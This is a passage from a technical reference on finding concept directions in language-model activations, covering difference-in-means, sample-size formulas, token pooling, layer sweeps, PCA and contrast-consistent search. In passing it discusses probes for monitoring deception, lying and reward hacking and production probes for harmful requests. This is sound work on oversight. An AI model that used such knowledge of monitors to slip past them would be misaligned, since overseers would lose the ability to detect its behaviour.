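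To test whether their vectors merely detect vocabulary, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten concept pairs and replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". The new vector had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one for eight pairs, but 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words gave cosines of at least 0.98 in every case. The vectors therefore rarely depend much on the most distinctive words, but they may still depend on wording, because many weaker differences in vocabulary remained. Hollowell's results are another reason for caution, because vectors built from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the context, already had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness.

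Some of this cannot be removed even in principle, because apologising is part of admitting an error. A partial solution is to add texts that use the concept's words in a different sense. For their test set, Wu and colleagues looked for related words with several meanings and had a model write texts that use the wrong meaning. Another check is to test on a held-out topic. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) fitted 20-dimensional subspaces to sentences that express a sentiment or a political leaning, and others to neutral sentences about the same topics. In all 40 settings tested, the subspaces from the expressive sentences captured more of the contrast on a held-out topic than the neutral ones did. But the neutral sentences did not match the wording of the expressive ones either, and the paper says that these controls do not completely separate concept, topic and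 vocabulary.

The vector can also reflect who wrote the texts. In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote the texts without it, so the difference between the sets includes the difference between the two writers. Feature Stories avoids this by using the same generator for both stories in a pair. Even so, the vectors from its two generators' stories were about 30 degrees apart, perhaps because each generator portrays the same concept differently. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also used two generators for its emotion stories, to separate findings about the emotions from artefacts of the texts.

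Other sources of variation were smaller. The vectors were similar whether the stories were presented as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's own answer, with mean cosines of roughly 0.9 or more. Vectors for concepts about presentation, such as verbosity and showing one's reasoning, changed the most, while the vector for comforting versus tormenting hardly changed. The contrast between poles in Mandarin also differed slightly from that in the other four languages, by 9–12% of the vector's length.

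### How many texts it takes

Even perfectly designed texts give only an estimate of the true difference v, because each text adds its own details. The larger the error in this estimate, the more texts are needed.

Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariance matrices of the activations for the two poles. The trace of such a matrix, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances over all 4,096 dimensions. The average of n independent texts misses the true average by an error whose expected squared length is tr Σ/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves this for a difference-in-means vector in which one of the two sets is fixed. If both sets are random samples of n texts, the errors add up to (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n. Dividing by the squared length of v gives κ/n, with

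κ = (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋) / ‖v‖².

An error that is spread over many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is then about 1 + κ/n times that of v, so

cosine of the estimate with the true difference ≈ 1/√(1 + κ/n).

Two estimates from separate texts have errors that are also nearly perpendicular to each other. Only the shared part v contributes to their dot product, so

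cosine between two independent estimates ≈ 1/(1 + κ/n).

With κ = 10 and ten texts per pole, for example, an estimate has a cosine of 0.71 with the true difference, and two estimates have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

The number of dimensions matters only through the total variance. In the earlier example of a rare concept, the noise had a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions and the concept shifted the activation by 5. If there are enough texts without the concept to make their average practically exact, κ is 4,096/25 ≈ 164. About 700 labelled examples are then enough for a cosine of 0.9, whereas principal component analysis requires 35 million unlabelled tokens.

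Scherbakov and colleagues measured the agreement between independent vectors, which makes it possible to check the formula. The comparison is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in their paper. With 8 stories per pole, the median cosine between two vectors was 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Solving for κ gives

κ = 8 × (1/0.47 − 1) ≈ 9 to 8 × (1/0.39 − 1) ≈ 12.5.

These values predict the agreement for larger samples:

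| Stories per pole | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.994–0.995 |

The prediction for 128 stories is right, but for 250 and 500 the vectors agree more closely than predicted, and both measurements imply a κ of only 2.5 to 3. The likely reason is a difference in sampling, described in an appendix to the paper. The experimenters drew the stories for each pole independently for samples of up to 128, but kept each story with its partner from the same situation for the larger ones.

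Keeping the pairs together cancels noise. If C is the covariance between the two stories of a pair, the variance of their difference is

tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋ − 2 tr C,

so κ falls as the stories share more. A drop from 9–12.5 to 2.5–3 means that about three quarters of the noise came from the shared situation, genre, language and generator. The number of texts needed for a cosine c with the true difference is n = κc²/(1 − c²), which gives:

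| Cosine with the true difference | Matched pairs (κ = 2.5–3) | Stories drawn independently (κ = 9–12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11–13 | 38–53 per pole |
| 0.95 | 23–28 | 83–116 per pole |
| 0.99 | 123–148 | 443–616 per pole |

These numbers apply to averages over whole stories for a typical concept in this dataset, and κ can be larger elsewhere. Braun compared vectors from subsets of multiple-choice questions with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the agreement, but after allowing for this, κ was still below about 30 for most behaviours.

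Some concepts need more texts than others. In Feature Stories, the vectors converged more slowly when the two poles used similar words. The slowest 5% in every model included truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation, which are the kinds of concepts that safety researchers want to find. A small pilot can help estimate how many texts a concept needs. The researcher builds two vectors from separate sets of n texts per pole, measures their cosine c, and computes κ = n(1/c − 1). A larger κ means the concept needs more texts.

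More texts reduce only the random error. If the texts differ in topic as well as in the concept, the estimate converges on a direction that contains both. Feature Stories built one vector from each of two generators, using about 500 stories per pole. Random error alone would leave a cosine of 0.98 or more between the vectors, but the measured cosine was about 0.87. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its generator, with the specific parts equally long and all three parts perpendicular to one another. Each vector then has a cosine of √0.87 ≈ 0.93 with the shared part, however many stories are used. If random error were the only problem, about 20 matched pairs would give the same accuracy. Averaging the two vectors raises the cosine to about 0.97. After the first hundred or so pairs, a second generator is therefore likely to help more than further stories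 from the same one. It would not reveal any habits that both generators share.

### Why a poor direction can classify well

With 8 stories per pole, the vectors in Feature Stories already separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. But by the formula above, their cosine with the true difference was only 0.62 to 0.69, an angle of about 46 to 51 degrees.

A direction can separate the two poles well while capturing only part of the shift between them. Suppose the poles lie 3 standard deviations apart along the true direction and the noise is the same in every direction. The AUROC along the true direction is then 0.98. Along a direction whose cosine similarity with the true one is 0.65, the poles are 1.95 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.92. Improving the cosine from 0.65 to 1 therefore raises the AUROC by only 0.06, and a score close to 1 leaves almost no room to distinguish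 a good direction from an excellent one.

Performance on the texts used to build the classifier says even less. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that N points in general position in d dimensions can be split by a hyperplane through the origin in

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points. If N is at most d, the formula also gives 2ᴺ, so a hyperplane exists for every possible labelling. At N = 2d, one exists for exactly half of the labellings, and in high dimensions the proportion drops steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this point.

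With d = 4,096, a linear classifier can therefore perfectly separate any 4,096 texts in general position, even if their labels are random. With random labels, perfect separation usually remains possible until the number of texts approaches 8,192. A study with 128 texts per pole has only 256 points, so many directions separate them without error. This is one reason researchers should always test probes on new texts.

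Even on new texts, a direction can score well by tracking something other than the concept. If all the texts about reward hacking are longer than the others, new texts from the same source will be longer too, and a direction for length will classify them correctly. More than one direction may also get a perfect score on held-out texts, given the earlier finding of Galeone and colleagues that two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect questions about invented things. A stricter test uses new texts that also differ in topic, writer and length, and compares the directions themselves.

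### Difference-in-means, logistic regression and whitening

Difference-in-means uses only the two averages. *Linear discriminant analysis* also takes into account how activations vary within each pole. Braun gives its direction as

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ_W is the covariance within the poles. Multiplying by its inverse is a form of whitening. *Logistic regression* instead adjusts a weight vector step by step until it predicts the labels as well as possible.

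In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Suppose half of the texts are about cats, and happiness varies strongly and equally in both halves. The difference in means is then (1, 0), the vector the model writes for "cat". Whitening suppresses the happiness direction, and if happiness varies strongly enough, the result is proportional to the reading vector, (1, −0.75).

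Now suppose the cat texts are also half a unit happier on average. The difference in means becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), which is partly a happiness direction. Whitening still gives (1, −0.75), because happiness also varies within each half. It can't correct for anything that varies only between the two halves, such as the style of a writer who wrote all the cat texts and none of the others.

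Whitening and logistic regression also need more data or additional assumptions. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and one computed from 256 texts has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal, as the template lens does, but the result then depends on the constant. In logistic regression, larger weights always improve the fit when the training texts are perfectly separable, so the direction depends on the penalty on large weights or on when training stops.

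Wu and colleagues compared difference-in-means with a linear probe trained by a logistic loss. They used 144 training texts for each of 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. An AI judge rated the steered answers for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, each from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
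|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 (by an AI judge) | 0.894 |

The first two methods detected concepts equally well, but difference-in-means steered more than twice as effectively. We would expect this if the probe had learned a vector that is good for reading the concept instead of the direction the model writes. Still, 0.239 is a low score. The mismatch between the two writers may be partly responsible, since Xenos and colleagues improved on difference-in-means by 75–151% on this benchmark when they filtered out variation shared with other concepts. The vector trained for both tasks steered better than both of them, but it was optimised to make the model produce texts with the concept, so it may work partly through something other than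 the concept's own direction.

Difference-in-means on well-matched texts is the natural way to find a feature direction as defined here. A trained probe or a whitened vector is better for monitoring, if there are enough varied texts to fit it.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and steering

The reciprocal of κ is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance within the two groups. Bhattarai and Alhanai used this ratio in their experiment with artificial activations, where it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery of the known direction. The formula for the cosine explains this correlation, because for a fixed number of texts, a higher 1/κ means a smaller random error and a better match, as long as the texts have no systematic fault.

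They tested whether the ratio predicts steering in real models. They built difference-in-means vectors for 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each vector, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grew as they increased the steering multiplier. The ratio correlated with this slope at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Across all models, the correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled for the dataset. How closely the differences for individual pairs align with the average difference predicted the slope almost as well. Braun had already found that this alignment predicts steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat, and that vectors for easier-to-steer behaviours converge with fewer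 texts.

Part of this correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. A larger distance between the averages raises the signal-to-noise ratio, but it also makes the vector longer, and a longer vector has a stronger effect at the same multiplier unless all vectors are first scaled to the same length. The experiments measured only preferences between given answers, and Bhattarai and Alhanai note that they did not check whether steering made free text less fluent.

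The ratio is still worth computing because it requires only activations already collected. A very low value means the texts are too few or too varied, or the model does not represent the contrast along one consistent direction at that layer. A high value is less conclusive, since two sets of texts that differ in length or topic will also have activations that are far apart.

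## Choosing the token positions and the layer to read

In a model with 32 layers, a story of 400 tokens produces 12,800 residual-stream vectors, one for each token at each layer. The difference-in-means procedure reduces each story to a single vector, so the researcher has to choose which of these to use. If the concept has an anchor token, the J-lens can show where that token ranks high. A concept like "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it" has no anchor token, so the researcher doesn't know in advance where in the story to look.

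### What each choice assumes

Many researchers read only the last token. Each position in a language model can draw only on itself and earlier text, so only the last position can reflect the whole story. But the model may no longer represent the concept there, for example if a story about faked test results ends with the programmer going home.

Averaging over all tokens assumes that the concept is present in much of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues average over each story except its first 50 tokens. The two stories of a pair start from the same situation, so their openings probably contain little about the concept. Leaving them out also removes the massive activation that often occurs at the first token.

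Another option is to project every token's activation onto a direction and keep the highest value, which assumes that at least one token shows the concept clearly. This requires an existing direction, so it can improve how a direction is read but can't supply the first one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a version that needs no direction and takes the maximum of each coordinate separately across tokens. The result depends on the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary.

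An *attention probe* learns from labelled texts which tokens to count. With h_t for the activation at token t, it computes

score = w₁(v·h₁) + w₂(v·h₂) + … + w_T(v·h_T), with w_t proportional to e^(q·h_t),

where the weights w add up to 1 and training sets both v and q. Concept Lens avoids the choice by reading only its fixed neutral sentence, on the assumption that the model still represents the concept while it processes unrelated words.

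### When averaging hides the concept

Suppose a text has T tokens and the concept raises the projection on v by a at k of them. Each token also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The concept then shifts the mean over the text by ak/T, while averaging reduces the noise only to 1/√T. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

(ak/T) / (1/√T) = ak/√T.

The maximum works differently. The highest of 400 noise values is typically about 3.0 and the highest of 4,000 about 3.6, so a single token with a shift of 5 usually stands out in either. For someone who already knows the direction, a text of 400 tokens gives:

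| Tokens with the concept | Shift at each | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 5 | over 0.99 | 0.69 |

The maximum is better for a concept that is strong in a few places, and the mean for one that is weak but widespread. Averaging over a short moving window and keeping the highest average combines the two. If 10 consecutive tokens each have a shift of 1.5, the mean over the whole text moves by 0.75 standard deviations and the highest of the 10 tokens is typically no higher than the noise, whereas the mean of those 10 tokens is 4.7 standard deviations above zero.

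Averaging helps less than the table suggests because real noise is correlated across tokens. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and the topic of a text shifts all of its tokens together.

Dilution does even more harm when building a direction. Suppose 4 of 400 tokens have a shift of 5 and the noise has a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Averaging over just those 4 tokens gives κ ≈ 82, where κ is the ratio of noise to squared signal from the previous section. Averaging over all 400 gives κ ≈ 8,200, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction then takes about 35,000 texts per pole instead of 350. In general, not knowing the positions multiplies the number of texts needed by T/k (here 400/4). The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues had a κ of only about 9 to 12.5 when drawn independently, so their concepts must be present in much of each story. For a concept that appears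 briefly in natural text, marking the relevant sentences by hand or with another model before averaging is worth the effort.

### The tokens that stand out

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested how many of the tokens in a passage about a concept reveal it. They used images and texts in which annotators had marked where each concept appears, and compared the scores of marked tokens with those of tokens from samples without the concept. On one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the comparison tokens, and most of the other marked tokens were indistinguishable from noise.

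They then tried to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in a sample, choosing the layer and the cut-off on separate validation data. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text datasets, as F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found:

| Reading | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
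| Mean | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Maximum | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection worked best with a cut-off that only the top 5–10% of marked tokens exceeded. Lower cut-offs added more noise than signal.

Goldberg and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. Suppose an attention head looks for the concept and also writes it. If s_i is the concept's score at token i, the head changes it to

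s_i + λ(α_i1 s_1 + α_i2 s_2 + …), with α_ij proportional to e^(γ s_i s_j),

where λ and γ are positive constants. A token with a high score attends mostly to other tokens with high scores, so it receives a larger addition and moves further ahead. In real models, removing heads of this type shrank the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did.

The task favours the maximum because a sample counts as positive even if only a small part of it expresses the concept. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on passages that mostly express a concept throughout, such as academic or bureaucratic prose. Averaged over 17 concepts and three models, the AUROC was 0.780 for a hierarchical window rule, 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum.

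These averages are less informative than they look. For four concepts, including hedging and causation, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.41. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the probes were systematically wrong on these concepts. That weakens Agarwal's conclusion that the models don't represent them in a usable form at the chosen layer. For all four, the texts without the concept were edited copies of the texts with it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer when a random split put one member of such a pair in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Keeping pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56. A similar leak may have distorted Agarwal's scores.

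### The reading has to match the direction

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from the last token of each text, in three models. Scoring new texts at the last token gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.983. Scoring every token with the same direction and taking the maximum lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. A direction fitted at the last token evidently does not transfer to other tokens, so this result is not evidence against taking the maximum with a direction built from all tokens. Rebuilding the direction from averaged activations gave results close to those from the last token, slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment.

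Averaging over the tokens of a response may be safer than reading only its last token if the direction has to work on unfamiliar texts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the two methods worked about equally well on texts like the training texts. On texts that differed more, averaging worked better, and the last token did no better than a random token.

Learned token weights need many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), they beat reading only the last token with 10,000 labelled examples, but the last token was best with 100. The weights are also harder to learn when the concept is rare, because few examples show which tokens matter. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention probes did consistently worse than simple averaging when one label was much rarer than the other, and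 that balancing the labels helped substantially.

Google DeepMind ran into the dilution problem in a deployed system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text, and training on long prompts required more than ten times the resources. Attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long texts. Two new designs generalised better. One replaces the weighted average with the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. The other takes attention-weighted averages in windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant, SWiM, which gives high-scoring windows more weight instead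 of keeping only one. The Gemini probes are good designs for monitoring a known concept, but because they also contain small nonlinear networks, they do not return a single feature direction.

### Using attention to find the position

If a prompt can describe the concept, the model's attention can help locate where the concept is active. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested this on 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. For each concept, they put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of 400 general statements. They then built a direction that distinguishes prompts with the instruction from those without it.

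The candidate reading positions were the four tokens that Llama-3.1-8B's chat format adds to the end of every prompt: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The choice of position made a large difference. Directions read at the opening marker steered 74.5% of fears successfully, compared with 10.3% for directions read at the closing marker, two tokens later. For moods, the closing marker was better, at 99.0% against 72.5%.

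One method picks, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction. Averaged over the five classes of concept, it steered 78.2% of concepts, compared with 61.3% for the best fixed token. Using the best fixed token for each class would have given 73.5%, so most of the gain comes from not using the same token for every class. Labelling each prompt by the token's attention to the instruction, instead of by whether it contained the instruction, raised the success rate above 90%.

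One can rank layers in the same way, by how often the chosen token's attention to the instruction is higher than chance. Steering the top-ranked layers worked better than steering the bottom-ranked ones. But in Llama-3.1-8B, steering all layers worked best, so the ranking was of little practical use there. As with persona vectors, the direction may partly represent having received an instruction, since the method selects tokens that attend to the instruction.

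*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to find the token position. The network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It chooses a token in each prompt and a 128-dimensional subspace of Llama3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Copying the Paris token's activation into the Vienna token within that subspace should make the model answer "France". Training rewards the network when this works and when unrelated attributes stay the same.

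On a benchmark that averages these two kinds of success, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a similar method that always used the last token of the name. The higher score came from a version that could read from one position and write to another. It usually read from the last token of a city's name and wrote to the second-to-last. When the network had to treat both prompts alike, its score dropped to 76.9%. If a concept sits at one position, reading and writing should both work there, so the extra flexibility may have helped the network change the answer without locating the concept better. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this general risk and restrict the network in several ways. HyperDAS also needs examples where the correct answer after a change is known, such as "France", which makes it hard to use for a concept like reward hacking.

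### Choosing a layer for reading or for steering

Researchers usually choose a layer with a *sweep*, building and testing a direction at every layer or at some of them. Sadeghi and Becker swept ten depths and measured both reading and steering. To compare steering fairly within a layer, they adjusted its strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The table shows some of their results for truthfulness. The steering effect is the change in the model's preference for true over false answers, in natural-log units.

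| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: steering | Gemma-3-12B: AUROC | Gemma-3-12B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 31% | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 56% | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.964 | 0.046 |
| 88% | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

The AUROC hardly changes between 44% and 56% of the way through Gemma, but steering loses more than 90% of its effect. The allowed side effect differed between layers, so the steering numbers are not exactly comparable, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop. For sentiment in Llama, by contrast, steering stayed strong from the middle of the model almost to the end. Measuring probe accuracy at each layer therefore can't show where to steer, and the best layers for steering one concept may not suit another.

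The direction used for steering should also differ from the one used for reading. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions from strongly whitened ones to the plain difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering extended closer to the difference in means than the best directions for reading did.

Studies disagree about the best layer, as expected when accuracy varies so little across the upper layers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* puts the best layer for truthfulness at 64–80% of the depth in seven Qwen2.5 models. Agarwal tested three layers in Llama-3.1-8B and chose the last of the three.

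### The best of many attempts

Trying four ways of pooling at 32 layers gives 128 combinations, and the best score among them will be partly luck. If the directions had nothing to do with the concept and the test set had 50 texts per pole, each AUROC would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the best of 128 independent attempts would be about 0.65. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but reporting only the best score still overstates the evidence.

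*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data instead of on separate validation data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the experimenters had chosen it on the test data.

Larger test sets reduce the problem. Sadeghi and Becker had nearly 3,000 held-out answers for truthfulness, enough that the best of 128 useless directions would reach only about 0.53. When they chose the layer on one half of their held-out data and reported the score on the other, their conclusions hardly changed. With a few hundred texts, it is better to use three separate sets: one to build the directions, one to choose the position and layer, and one for the final score. Both members of a matched pair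 have to be in the same set. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels shows how high the winning score would be by chance.

### One concept may have several directions at different depths

A sweep that keeps only the best layer can also miss structure in other layers. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, such as credibility and negation, through every layer of 35 models. Henry measured separation as the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the typical spread within each group, which equals √(2/κ). A layer with half the separation therefore needs four times as many texts for an equally accurate direction.

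The separation often rose and fell more than once. Henry calls each stretch between two low points a Concept Allocation Zone and counts an average of 2.2 zones per concept per model. The count depends on the minimum peak size. In GPT-2-XL, raising that minimum from 0.5% to 10% of the highest separation reduced the total across all seven concepts from ten zones to seven.

More important for a search, the directions at an early and a late peak were quite different, with an average cosine between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. That is well above chance, but a direction from one peak would be a poor substitute for one from the other. Henry does not settle whether these are two separate features or one that gradually rotates, and the revised paper withdraws an earlier claim of an abrupt transition.

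The zones have not proved useful for deciding where to intervene. Henry made seven predictions, including that the middle of a zone would be the best place to remove a concept, and the revised paper confirms none of them. In some older models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the choice of layer made little difference to removal. Directions taken just after a zone were more precise than those from its peak in 69% of 493 trials, but only 53% beat a control at matched depth. Reading from a deeper layer therefore probably explains most of the advantage.

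All of these curves come from the final token. Henry cites work in which a model represented the harmfulness of a request at the last token of the request, but its own refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. A layer sweep at only one of these positions could miss the other concept, so the search has to cover positions and layers together.

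## Searching the statistics of activations

All the methods for building a direction from texts require someone to sort the texts by the concept first. A researcher who can't do that can still run the model on unsorted text and look for structure in the activations, such as a direction along which the activations vary a lot, a direction that satisfies a logical rule, or a large set of directions that together account for the activations. This search can find concepts nobody has named, but it returns whatever is statistically prominent, which may not be the concept the researcher wants.

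### Principal components of many answers to one prompt

On ordinary text, the first principal components often reflect attention sinks or topic. A researcher can avoid some of this by choosing texts that differ in little besides the concept of interest. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave a model the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness in word choice that the answers differed. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer and kept the first two principal components. Because the prompt is fixed, the topic stays roughly the same and style accounts for more of the variation.

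To label a component, they steered the model along it in both directions. They then had Llama-3-8B give a one-word name for the most prominent stylistic difference between the two texts, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

Mallavarapu and Gu also asked people which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts, and collected 245 requests. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a request. A high match rate is partly expected, because each prompt had about 12 requests and a generic label like "formality" will often match one of them. When they ran PCA on sentence embeddings of the same answers instead of the model's activations, 38.4% of the labels matched. This difference is better evidence than the 72.8% alone that the activations contain directions for style. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the leading components mostly reflected formatting, and only 35.3% of the labels matched.

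The one-word label is a problem for a concept without an anchor token, since "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it" would be labeled "deceptive" at best. The model's answers also have to vary in the relevant respect, and the concept has to dominate the variation among them. With 30 answers in 4,096 dimensions, the spiked-covariance threshold requires the concept to add about 12 times as much variance as the noise has in any one direction. To look for reward hacking, one could sample many solutions to a task on which the model sometimes cheats, but length or programming style might still account for more of the variation.

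### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to look for a direction with a known logical property. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for finding what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so CCS looks for a direction that respects this rule.

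For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the experimenters write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They record the activation for each text and subtract the average over all texts with the same answer. Without this step, the search would mostly find the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". A probe then turns each activation h into a probability that the text is true,

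p = σ(v·h + b),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, training adjusts v and b to minimise the average of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term gets smaller as the lower probability approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

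Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate. When they put incorrectly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%, so the direction was evidently tracking something other than what the model was about to say.

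### Why the most prominent feature wins

Truth is not the only feature that satisfies this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of the questions does so equally well. Let g be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and suppose a probe outputs p₊ = g and p₋ = 1 − g. The loss is then

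(g − (1 − (1 − g)))² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0,

which is the best possible value, although the probe only tells even questions from odd ones. The proof does not show that a linear probe could compute such a property from real activations, or that training would find it.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla-70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. On the normal prompts, CCS, PCA and a clustering method all did well at separating positive from negative reviews. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point.

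To produce this result, the activations must contain a direction for a combination of the word and the answer, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". A direction for "Banana" alone could not have produced it, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and the word's contribution cancels when the method compares them. The combination was more prominent than the sentiment of the review, although hardly anyone would think to look for it.

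In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might represent what Alice believes, or only whether the answer repeats the word attributed to her. When the prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, nearly half of the CCS runs followed her, but PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers.

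CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than expected from their accuracies. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which PCA on the differences between paired texts was 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from the pairs, and very little from the consistency rule. Anyone who can write such pairs may as well start with PCA.

Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They did not measure how many such features a model has, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

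As a partial remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This should help when a distraction like "Banana" splits the data into visible groups, but less when the distraction is subtle.

Later tests suggest that the problem is general. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested whether methods could label political statements by factual correctness. All but one of the methods produced labels that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their correctness. Distracting patterns of punctuation or grammatical tense in mathematics problems did much less harm, usually changing accuracy by less than five percentage points. A distraction therefore has to be prominent to the model to do much harm, and a pattern that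 is visible in the text may not be.

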